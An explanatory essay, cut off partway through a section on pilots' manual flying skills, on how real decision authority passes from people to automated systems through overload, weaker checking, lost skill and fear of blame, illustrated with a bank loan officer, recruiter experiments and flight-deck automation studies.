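# How human decision authority passes to automated systems that outperform people at bounded tasks

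## What it means to hold a decision

Banks, courts, hospitals, armies and software companies use automated systems to recommend or make decisions that their staff once made alone. Many of these systems handle one narrow task, and some make fewer mistakes at it than the people who did it before. The institution usually keeps a person in charge, with the right to reject what the system proposes. But that person may come to reject almost nothing, and the system then decides most cases even though nobody chose to give it that role.

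Suppose a program at a bank estimates the chance that each loan applicant will repay, then recommends approving or refusing the loan. A loan officer signs each decision. Bank policy lets her depart from the recommendation whenever she sees a reason, but she has not done so for a year. These facts don't show whether she or the program is deciding the loans. She may have read every file carefully and agreed each time, or she may have stopped reading them months ago, and the bank's list of approved loans could look much the same in both cases.

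### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their examples are all human, such as shareholders with little control over their board or executives who rubber-stamp whatever the divisions send up, but the definitions also fit machines well enough. The loan officer has formal authority, which includes the right to overrule advice, but may lack real authority. The program has no rights and need not want anything, but it has real authority to the extent that its output determines what happens to the applicant.

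A person can have the right to overrule a system without being able to do so. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that a person can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has enough control to take it. Without both, they warn, the arrangement makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

How would the bank find out where real authority lies? It would probably start with the override rate, the share of cases in which the officer departs from the recommendation. The figure is cheap to collect and easy to misread. Two people who think alike will agree all day without either following the other, and so may an officer and a program. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count only the cases where the two differ. Their reliance level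 is a conditional probability:

γ = Pr(final decision = machine's recommendation | machine's recommendation ≠ person's own judgement)

Suppose the officer accepted all 1,000 recommendations last year. Her own view may have differed on four files or on 150, and she gave way each time. The bank learns very little if there were only four disagreements. In both cases γ is 1 and the override rate is zero, but the program changed many outcomes only in the second. To tell the cases apart, someone has to record her view before the recommendation appears. A bank ordinarily has no reason to do this, but researchers do it routinely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 took a first answer, showed the advice and then took a final answer.

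How often the overrides are right also matters. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which a machine is correct 66.7% of the time and a person follows 66.7% of its recommendations. If she rejects exactly the wrong recommendations, all the final decisions are correct. If she rejects only correct ones, accuracy drops to 33.3%, even though the override rate is the same. Overrides that are mostly right suggest that the officer has private information, meaning relevant facts the machine lacks, such as that the applicant's employer is about to close. Overrides that are mostly wrong show that she still holds real authority but uses it badly, which gives the bank a reason to take it away.

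Time per case is cruder evidence. An officer who signs fifteen seconds after opening a file that takes four minutes to read has not formed a judgement on it. Taking longer is weaker evidence that she has formed one, since she may have spent the time looking for reasons to support the system's recommendation.

The most direct test is to change the machine's advice and see whether the outcome changes. The bank could take old files, reverse the recommendation on a random half and have officers decide them again. The officers have kept real authority if their decisions follow the contents of the file, and have lost it to the program if they follow the recommendation whatever the file contains. Most results would presumably fall somewhere in between, so real authority is better treated as a matter of degree. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions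 a similar proposal, "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff rely too heavily on AI.

### Bounded tasks, and three ways to be better than a person

We can say that a machine outperforms people only if there is a task on which to compare them. A bounded task has defined inputs, a limited set of possible answers and an agreed way to score the result. Guo and colleagues break a decision task into five parts, and lending has all of them: a fact that will settle who was right (whether the borrower repays), a process that generates cases (the stream of applicants), information for the decision-maker (the applicant's file and the program's output), a set of actions (lend or refuse) and a scoring rule (the bank's profit or loss).

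Much of banking lies outside those five parts, including how much risk the bank should carry, whether it owes something to a town where it is the only lender, and whether profit is the right score at all. Whoever set up the task, not the program, settled these questions, perhaps without much thought.

Within a bounded task, "better than human" can mean at least three things, and what the bank should do depends a good deal on which one applies. The invented figures below show the percentage of correct decisions on two kinds of applicant.

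| Who decides | Salaried (80% of files) | Self-employed (20% of files) | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 90 | 60 | 84 |
| Officer alone | 80 | 75 | 79 |
| Officer takes the self-employed, program the rest | 90 | 75 | 87 |
| Officer takes a random fifth of files, program the rest | 88 | 63 | 83 |

The program is better on average, 84 to 79, but the officer does better on self-employed applicants because she understands them and the program does not. Dividing the cases sensibly between them raises the score to 87, so the program's higher average is a poor argument for removing her. If the program had also scored 80 on the self-employed, it would have beaten her on both kinds of file, and the accuracy argument for keeping her would be much weaker. Some argument would remain, because an officer with private information about a particular applicant may still beat a program that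 is more accurate in every category the bank records.

The last row illustrates the remaining sense, in which the machine alone beats a person who has the machine's help. The officer decides as many files as in the row above, but she picks the wrong ones, so she and the program together do worse than the program alone. These numbers are invented, but Guo and colleagues cite many experiments in which people advised by an AI did worse than the AI alone. A machine can therefore be better than an assisted person and still be worse than an unassisted one on some cases.

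Guo and colleagues also offer a way to find out what went wrong. Their baseline is the better of the two scores that person and machine reach separately. Their benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both recommendations and the file and always picks the better bet. The gap between baseline and benchmark, Δ, is the most that combining the two could add. They then compute Rᵐ, the best score open to someone who follows the machine exactly as often as the real person does, and compare it with the real person's score, B. The shortfall splits in two:

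- reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ)/Δ, comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall;
- discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B)/Δ, comes from following it on the wrong cases.

If the two losses add up to more than 1, the officer has done worse than the baseline, and the institution would have scored higher by leaving every case to either the officer or the program, whichever was better alone. The two losses also have different remedies. Telling the officer how accurate the program is may correct reliance loss, but it will not help her see which of its recommendations are bad.

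### Four grades of human involvement

Institutions can give a person several roles alongside an automated system. In direct decision-making, a loan officer judges each application herself and acts on that judgement, with or without a score in the file. In case approval, the program proposes a decision, and no loan is granted or refused until she accepts or rejects the proposal. Engineers often call this having a human in the loop. In exception monitoring, the program issues decisions itself while she watches and may intervene, as a human on the loop. In rule-setting, she does not see individual cases before they are decided. She and her colleagues set the aims and limits, such as a maximum size for automatic loans, and review the results in bulk.

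Case approval, exception monitoring and rule-setting are all forms of supervision. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction based on timing. Real-time oversight, which covers approval and monitoring, corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm. Most rule-setting falls under systemic oversight, which examines outputs in aggregate over days or weeks and ends in retraining or redesign.

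These grades derive from the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At the first level, the person does the whole job up to execution. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, which is case approval. At the sixth, it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it, which is close to exception monitoring. From the seventh upwards, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards. The scale has no level for rule-setting because it describes how a person and a computer share a single action and leaves out how people decide what the computer is for.

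Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale responded to the notion, popular at the time, that a system was either automated or it wasn't. Its makers never meant it as a guide to design, but others used it as one, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to computer automation implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman (2020) puts them on separate axes so that a designer can aim for high levels of both.

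The loan officer example supports the objection. Approving each case formally gives her more control than setting the rules would, because no loan goes through without her signature. But if she signs everything, she has less control than a colleague who never opens a file but lowers the limit on automatic loans when defaults rise. The grade describes only the formal arrangement, so a person's real authority within it has to be measured.

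### Automation bias, complacency and warranted reliance

The officer may have gone a year without an override because of either of two weaknesses that have established names, or for a reason that involves no weakness on her part.

Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to error when a person acts on wrong advice from the machine or overlooks a problem that the machine failed to flag. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

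Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, find that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Earlier research had mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately, but their review explains both through attention. The two can still look different in practice. A loan officer who has a queue of phone calls and stops doing spot checks is complacent, while one who opens the file, sees a recent bankruptcy and approves the loan because the screen shows "approve" is showing automation bias.

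Reliance on a machine is warranted to the extent that its record on a given kind of case, compared with one's own, justifies following it. Warranted reliance can still lead to mistakes. Suppose a program is right on 95 files in 100, an officer is right on 85, and nothing in a file helps her spot the program's errors. Her best policy is to follow the program every time, and the five bad decisions she will sign in every hundred do not mean that her judgement is poor. If she rejected the program's advice even though it was more accurate than her own view, she would be showing algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-reliance.

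Much experimental work would still count those five signatures against her. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. A newer approach also considers the person's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) limits "over-reliance" to cases where a person was right at first and changed her mind after receiving wrong advice. It treats cases where person and machine agreed from the start as showing nothing about reliance. This approach is an improvement, but it still judges each decision by its outcome.

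Guo and colleagues show that the traditional view can lead to a contradiction. When an advised person beats her own unaided score but falls short of the machine's, she apparently should have followed it more. Yet researchers who sort the errors in such experiments find that most came from accepting bad advice, which the same view counts as following the machine too much. Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by asking how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would have followed the machine. For an officer with nothing to add to a better program, the answer is every time, so a high agreement rate alone does not prove bias. How far the laboratory findings apply to experienced staff is also uncertain, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices.

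The officer may have good reasons to rely on the program and still not hold the decision. If someone reversed the program's recommendations in the 95-to-85 example without telling her, she would sign the reversed ones. A biased officer would do the same, so both have lost real authority. Unlike the biased officer, she would stop following the program if its record got worse and someone showed her the record.

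## The argument that authority moves without a handover

The loan officer who signs every recommendation for a year never agreed to give up her decisions, and no manager asked her to. One explanation is that each step on the way was the sensible thing to do at the time. It has five premises:

1. At some bounded task, a machine is more accurate, faster or cheaper than the people who do it.
2. When the two disagree, a person who answers for the results does better to follow the machine, unless she has private information.
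3. As the machine improves, checking its work pays less, so people put less effort into checking and lose some of the skill it takes.
4. Heavy workloads, competition and fear of blame penalise those who still decide for themselves.
5. Formal authority can stay where it is, so nobody ever has to choose a handover.

If all five hold, real authority passes to the machine through practical necessity, even if none of the people involved is lazy or foolish.

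### Earlier versions of the argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, observed that a machine can outdo people at a task just by being faster and more precise, without being more intelligent than they are. Programs of the time could already beat their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener worried that people might work out what such a machine was doing only after it had finished, when criticism no longer helped. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may be bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the machines on any day, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener also compared the machine to a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, who must often have dominated a less intelligent master instead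 of obeying him.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with having people monitor automated industrial plants. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge asked how human judgement that was not good enough to make the decisions could be good enough to tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this monitoring "an impossible task", which is too strong for some kinds of checking. A loan officer who predicts defaults badly can still notice that the program has mixed up two applicants with the same name.

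The best-known statement of the idea comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. It appears in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, a manifesto he wrote under the initials FC (1995) and that *The Washington Post* printed on 19 September 1995. Kaczynski thought it unlikely that people would hand power to machines or that machines would seize it. Instead, people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. They would accept them because those decisions brought better results. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.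 Kaczynski assumed machines that do everything better than people and drew a conclusion about the whole of society, which is a much larger claim than the one about bounded tasks.

### A machine that does the task better

This premise is easy to satisfy in many bounded tasks. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua paid professional recruiters to judge from CVs whether job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Without help, the recruiters were right 72% of the time. In an earlier project, about 400 software engineers had written programs to predict the same ability, and the best program was right on about 85% of the CVs.

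The difficulty is that an institution often knows only that the machine does better on the part of the job that produces a score. The machine may be no better at the rest, or worse. Dell'Acqua could score the recruiters only because the CVs came from an OECD survey that had also tested people's numeracy, and the instructions ruled out every other consideration. An ordinary employer has no such test and wants more than numeracy. Similarly, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so it cannot score its refusals.

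This objection limits what the institution can justifiably conclude, but the institution can still adopt the program. It may choose a program that is no more accurate than its staff because the program is faster or cheaper, and governments have adopted machines that were clearly worse.

### Whom to follow when they disagree

Suppose the bank's program is right on 95% of files and the officer on 85%. Each file has two possible answers, and their errors are independent, meaning the officer is no more likely to be wrong on files the program gets wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The program is right and the officer wrong on 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of files, and the reverse holds on 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. When they disagree, the program is right 14.25 times out of 18.5, or about 77% of the time. If the program were 99% accurate, it would be right in about 95% of disagreements.

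The table gives the same calculation for 2,000 files, of which the officer alone would get 1,700 right, and adds two cases in which the errors are not independent.

| Program and errors | Disagreements | Program right | Officer right | Program's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, independent errors | 370 | 285 | 85 | 77% |
| 99% accurate, independent errors | 314 | 297 | 17 | 95% |
| 95% accurate, officer shares 80 of its 100 errors | 240 | 220 | 20 | 92% |
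| 95% accurate, no shared errors | 400 | 300 | 100 | 75% |

She and the program often make errors on the same files, because a misleading file can mislead both. This strengthens the case for following the program. A 95% accurate program gets 1,900 files right and she gets 1,700, so it is right in 200 more of their disagreements than she is, however the errors are arranged. Shared errors reduce the number of disagreements without changing that lead, so the program is right in a larger share of them. They also make her agreement a weaker safeguard. Both are wrong on 15 of the 1,630 files they agree about if their errors are independent, but on 80 of 1,760 if she shares 80 of the program's errors.

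Private information is a better reason to resist. Suppose the officer has met the applicants in 500 of the 2,000 files and knows which files those are. She is right about 99% of them, and the program is right about 95%. They will disagree on about 30 of the 500, and she will be right on about 25 of those. If she overrules the program there and follows it everywhere else, the bank gets 1,920 files right instead of 1,900, even though her own average over all files is still 85%. The gain is modest, and it disappears if the program also reaches 99% on those 500 files.

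It also depends on her knowing when she is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 low-confidence items in which participants saw an AI model's two candidate answers. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only somewhat able to tell good advice from bad. An officer who has met the applicant has more information than these participants did, so she may well do better.

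Some mistakes also cost more than others. Suppose a bad loan loses the bank $10,000 and a wrongly refused one loses it $1,000 in profit. The program recommends a loan that the officer would refuse, and the program has a 77% chance of being right. The expected loss is 0.23 × $10,000 = $2,300 if she approves the loan and 0.77 × $1,000 = $770 if she refuses it. She should refuse, although the program is probably right. But this objection applies only if the program was built to maximise accuracy. If the bank built it to maximise profit, the recommendation already accounts for both losses.

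People also follow machines that are less accurate than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept a machine's advice or work out the answer herself, which takes effort. If she gains $2 for a right answer and loses $2 for a wrong one, being ten percentage points more accurate than the machine is worth 40 cents a case to her. If the effort costs her more than that, it is rational for her to follow the less accurate machine. Other people reject machines that are more accurate than they are, like the judges who reject a more accurate score at bail hearings. The 77% figure is therefore a reason to follow the program, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

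### Why checking stops paying

An officer who doesn't want to follow blindly can check the program's work. A check is worth making if

machine's error rate × share of errors the check catches × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose an error costs $1,000, and a check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. If the program is wrong on 5% of files, each check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 on average, which is more than it costs. At an error rate of 2.5% it saves $20, the same as it costs, and at 1% it saves $8. Below 2.5%, a bank loses money by checking every file.

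The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If an error costs $1 million, checking pays until the program is wrong in fewer than one in 40,000 cases. The bank can also check selectively. A program that is wrong on 1% of all files may be wrong on 6% of files from self-employed applicants, where a check saves $48. So the rule justifies ending blanket checks before it justifies ending all checks.

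However, the officer may not keep catching 80% of errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so greater accuracy can make checking more expensive. If the officer catches only 40% of errors once they become rare, the threshold doubles to 5%.

The calculation so far has treated the bank's loss as the officer's own, but normally the bank has to pay her to care about it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study a reviewer whose effort the employer cannot see. If the employer pays for correct answers, the reviewer's effort affects her pay only when the AI is wrong, which happens less often as the AI improves. In a simple version of their model, full effort on a task costs the reviewer 0.5 units. To make her catch half the AI's errors, the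 employer must offer 10 units per correct answer when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 50 units when it is wrong 1% of the time and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on observed accuracy can prevent the cost from rising, although a cleverly designed one may slow the rise. Ordinary spot checks don't prevent it either, because the AI is nearly always right on the checked cases too.

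Yin and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is the best answer to this premise. The employer deliberately makes the AI wrong on a small share of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects. In the same simple model, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 units makes the reviewer catch half of all errors, however accurate the AI becomes. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.25 units per task. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors, and Yin and colleagues treat this as an open practical question. Bainbridge considered artificial failures in 1983 and rejected them because operators would stop trusting the system. That objection seems weaker when the employer tells reviewers in advance that some errors will be planted, as in Yin and colleagues' scheme. But the employer has to run the scheme and keep paying for it, perhaps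 for years in which the AI makes hardly any mistakes of its own.

### Choosing a less reliable machine

An organisation that expects its staff to put in less effort could also buy a less capable AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows when this would make sense. In its model, an organisation first gives either an employee or an AI the final say. The employee then decides how hard to look for a good option, while the AI finds the organisation's best option with a fixed probability and no effort. Whichever lacks the final say tells the other what it has found. The employee works less as the AI gets better, because her search matters less often, and even less if the AI has the final say.

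A numerical case shows what this can do. Let the best option be worth 100 to the organisation and the employee's favourite be worth 80. The AI has the final say and finds the best option with probability E. With the simple effort cost that Athey and colleagues use, the employee finds her favourite with probability 1 − E, so the organisation can expect

100E + 80(1 − E)²

Without an AI, the organisation gets 80, because in this example the employee then always finds her option. An AI that succeeds either a quarter or half of the time reduces the total to 70. The organisation gains from having an AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

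Where a more reliable AI would make results worse, an organisation may prefer one less reliable than the best available, to keep its employee making an effort. If the employee has the final say, the organisation may even prefer what Athey and colleagues call an antagonistic AI, which is biased towards options she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid accepting them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a related finding by Guan and colleagues, that the machine most accurate on its own may not produce the best joint result.

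This objection to the drift of authority has limited scope. In the example, a machine that succeeds 90% of the time brings the organisation about 91, so there is no longer any reason to hold it back. Athey and colleagues conclude that a perfect AI would get the final say.

### What recruiters did with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 recruiters, each of whom judged 44 CVs for an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three had programs that were right more than 99%, about 85% and about 75% of the time, respectively. He told each of these three groups its program's accuracy in the instructions. Everyone judged four CVs unaided and eight more under the assigned condition, with feedback after each. He analyzed the remaining 32 CVs and excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention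 check.

| Program | Correct decisions | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment is famous for finding that people did better with the worse program. The results are less clear than HBS AI Institute's 2026 retelling, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, suggests by calling them "clear and striking". The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, favoured the weaker program more strongly, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit.

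The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger, but the difference is usually attributed to the wrong group. Recruiters with the 85% program spent about as long on each CV as those with no program, while those with the 75% program spent one and a half times as long. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people work harder when they know a machine is unreliable, but weak evidence that a good machine makes them work less than they would without one.

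Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reaches a conclusion that fits the argument for drift better. Recruiters who had advice from the 85% program made the right decision 74% of the time, so the employer would have done better without them. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the two groups received only slightly different instructions and the result was barely statistically significant. Another complaint is that the instructions described the better program more favorably and also gave it a higher figure, so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters responded to.

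The group of recruiters with the nearly perfect program went against its advice on about 15% of CVs, even though they knew its record. This algorithm aversion lowered their accuracy by about 15 points. They had only an hour to learn that they should defer to the program, while an officer who sees her overrides go wrong for a year has more opportunity to learn this.

### How skill declines

People can be paid to put in effort again, but lost skill is harder to recover. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring an automatic plant may have become an inexperienced one. Yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills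 of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

This decline strengthens the case for following the machine. If the officer's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, the program, which is 95% accurate, is right in 86% of their disagreements instead of 77%. Her checks probably catch fewer errors too, so fewer checks are worth making.

Practice can slow the process. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on simulators if that was impossible. A bank could have its officers decide some files without seeing the recommendation. But Bainbridge noted that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. A manager looking for savings will find that spending hard to defend.

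### Workload, competition and blame

An officer who needs four minutes to read a file can read 120 in an eight-hour day. If the bank uses the program to process 600 applications a day and leaves her to approve them, she has 48 seconds for each. Paying her more won't help much because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, even a motivated supervisor has limited capacity. A more accurate program reduces only the work of judging its output. Someone still has to act on whatever the bank accepts, and that work grows with the number of cases. The bank could have a second AI do the checking, but if a person remains accountable, somebody must check that AI too.

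Competition can push in the same direction. A bank whose officers read every file will answer customers more slowly than a rival whose officers don't, and will probably charge more. This is plausible, but the models in Athey and colleagues and in Yin and colleagues don't include a rival firm, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters didn't face one. The pressure will vary with the market, and a regulator can remove some of it by requiring every bank to do the same review.

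Fear of blame can lead the officer to follow a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she has heard something about an applicant that makes her 60% sure the program is wrong. The bank would want her to overrule it. But if she overrules it and is mistaken, the mistake is hers alone, whereas if she follows it and the loan fails, she can point to the recommendation. If her superiors would blame her twice as much for wrongly overruling the program as for wrongly following it, her expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overruling and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following. She would have to be more than two-thirds sure the program is wrong before overruling it carried less expected blame than following it.

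These pressures depend on choices that managers and lawmakers can change. A bank can hire more officers. It can also punish officers more severely for signing carelessly than for overriding the machine in good faith, so that fear of blame makes them read the file. The fourth premise is therefore the least general of the five. It describes many workplaces, but it doesn't follow from the machine's accuracy.

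### Why nobody has to choose a handover

Aghion and Tirole also model how real authority can pass to someone who has no formal authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of them so bad that doing nothing is better than picking one blindly. Each tries to find out what the projects are worth. If the superior succeeds, she picks the one she likes best. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal. She is free to refuse it, but their interests overlap enough that she is better off with his project than with none.

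The subordinate therefore has real authority whenever he is informed and his superior is not. If she learns what she needs to know in 90% of cases and he does in 80%, he effectively decides 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases. If her workload grows until she is informed in only 20% of cases, he decides 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, even though her job title and her right to overrule him have not changed. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes of this shift, and both are familiar to people who approve a machine's output.

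A subordinate puts in less effort if his superior keeps overruling him, so the organisation has a reason to let some of his poorer proposals through. A program does not get worse when it is overruled, so the officer can overrule it as often as she likes, which ought to help her. But she may have no way of becoming informed again. Aghion and Tirole's superior can always work harder at finding out what the projects are worth. An officer who has lost the skill cannot do that quickly, and Wiener's factory owner learned the relevant fact too late to use it.

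The bank did make choices. It bought the program and set the caseload, and a manager who sees a year without overrides and changes nothing has accepted the result. The bank is therefore responsible, and it should not be able to excuse itself by saying that authority drifted. But buying a program to speed up lending is a different decision from deciding that officers will no longer judge loans, and the bank can make the first without ever discussing the second.

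Some institutions discuss the transfer of authority. In Athey and colleagues' model, the organisation openly assigns the final say before any work begins. When a real organisation does this, people can ask who made that decision and why. Without such a discussion, a bank officer's job description may stay the same even after she stops making her own judgements, and the bank would need a record of those judgements to find out when she stopped.

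## Flight decks: monitoring the autopilot and obeying the collision alarm

On airliners, authority has passed to machines in two ways. Autopilots and flight computers took over the flying piece by piece, and pilots now monitor them. The collision alarm has authority because a written rule requires pilots to obey it, even if an air traffic controller has ordered the opposite. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied both arrangements closely.

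An autopilot moves the controls and an autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management computer stores the route and steers the aircraft between waypoints. An alerting system monitors the engines and instruments and displays a warning when something fails. Pilots can switch off most of this equipment, and procedures require them to keep checking it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) explains, for example, that when the computer works out where the descent should begin, the crew is expected to make its own rough calculation. In principle, then, the pilots do exception monitoring and can take back direct control at any moment.

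### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the first experiments to measure this kind of monitoring. Forty people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

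After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied in reliability. When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught nearly all the missed malfunctions with either routine.

Some of the complacent participants had the unreliable routine, so they seem to have relaxed because the machine was consistent rather than because it was good. This complicates the argument that people check less as a machine improves, since they may also check less when a mediocre machine behaves the same way every day.

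Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators watch instruments, objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. Someone who monitors several instruments and checks each as often as its past reliability warrants will still miss failures that happen between checks. His objection is fair, because the group with the changing routine showed that closer watching was possible, but not that it was worth taking attention away from steering and fuel.

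Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) avoided part of this problem by including a group with no automation. Eighty students flew a simulator and had to keep a moving target centred, press a button as they passed each waypoint and respond when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid was silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

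Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the average scores, from which the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The study is famous for the errors made by students who had the aid. They missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges would have shown that the instructions were wrong.

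The bottom row matters just as much to anyone deciding whether to buy the aid, because students did better with it overall. But someone who obeyed every instruction and did nothing else would have scored 88, and the students, who also had infallible gauges, scored less than one event higher. They correctly handled between five and six of the 12 events that the aid got wrong, but mishandled five of the 88 that it got right.

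Too much trust in the aid does not explain this very well, because the students underestimated it. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time. They also did not put the attention they saved into steering, since the two groups steered about equally well. Students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors, but they may have thought so because they had caught more of those instructions.

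Airliners have two pilots, but in Skitka's next experiment, 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone. Displaying "Verify" with each instruction didn't help, nor did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut the number of wrong instructions students obeyed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but made no difference to the number of events they missed.

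Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that both experts and novices are complacent and that simple practice doesn't cure this. It also finds that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Even the students who had been taught about these errors obeyed more than two in five wrong instructions, but Skitka's result suggests that training can at least reduce one kind of error.

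### A false engine fire

Because students in a laboratory have little experience and little at stake, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in *Automation Bias* (1998). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist.

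Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Checking the other indicators would have taken the pilots very little time, and when they had time to think about it, they did not themselves consider it reasonable to act on a warning that was only probably true. One could still defend their decision, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down and ignoring a real fire could be disastrous.

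Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. If an airline asked its crews whether they had checked a warning before acting on it, it might get honest but wrong answers. This is a good reason to prefer flight recordings, or experiments that change the machine's advice, to people's accounts of how they decided.

Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of which group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers sorted pilots by how accountable they felt only afterwards, so this second finding may only show that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more. The results still suggest that managers will not get more checking just by announcing who will answer for mistakes.

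### Which skills last

A pilot who monitors the autopilot well still has to be able to fly by hand if the automation stops working. Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off the automation in stages.

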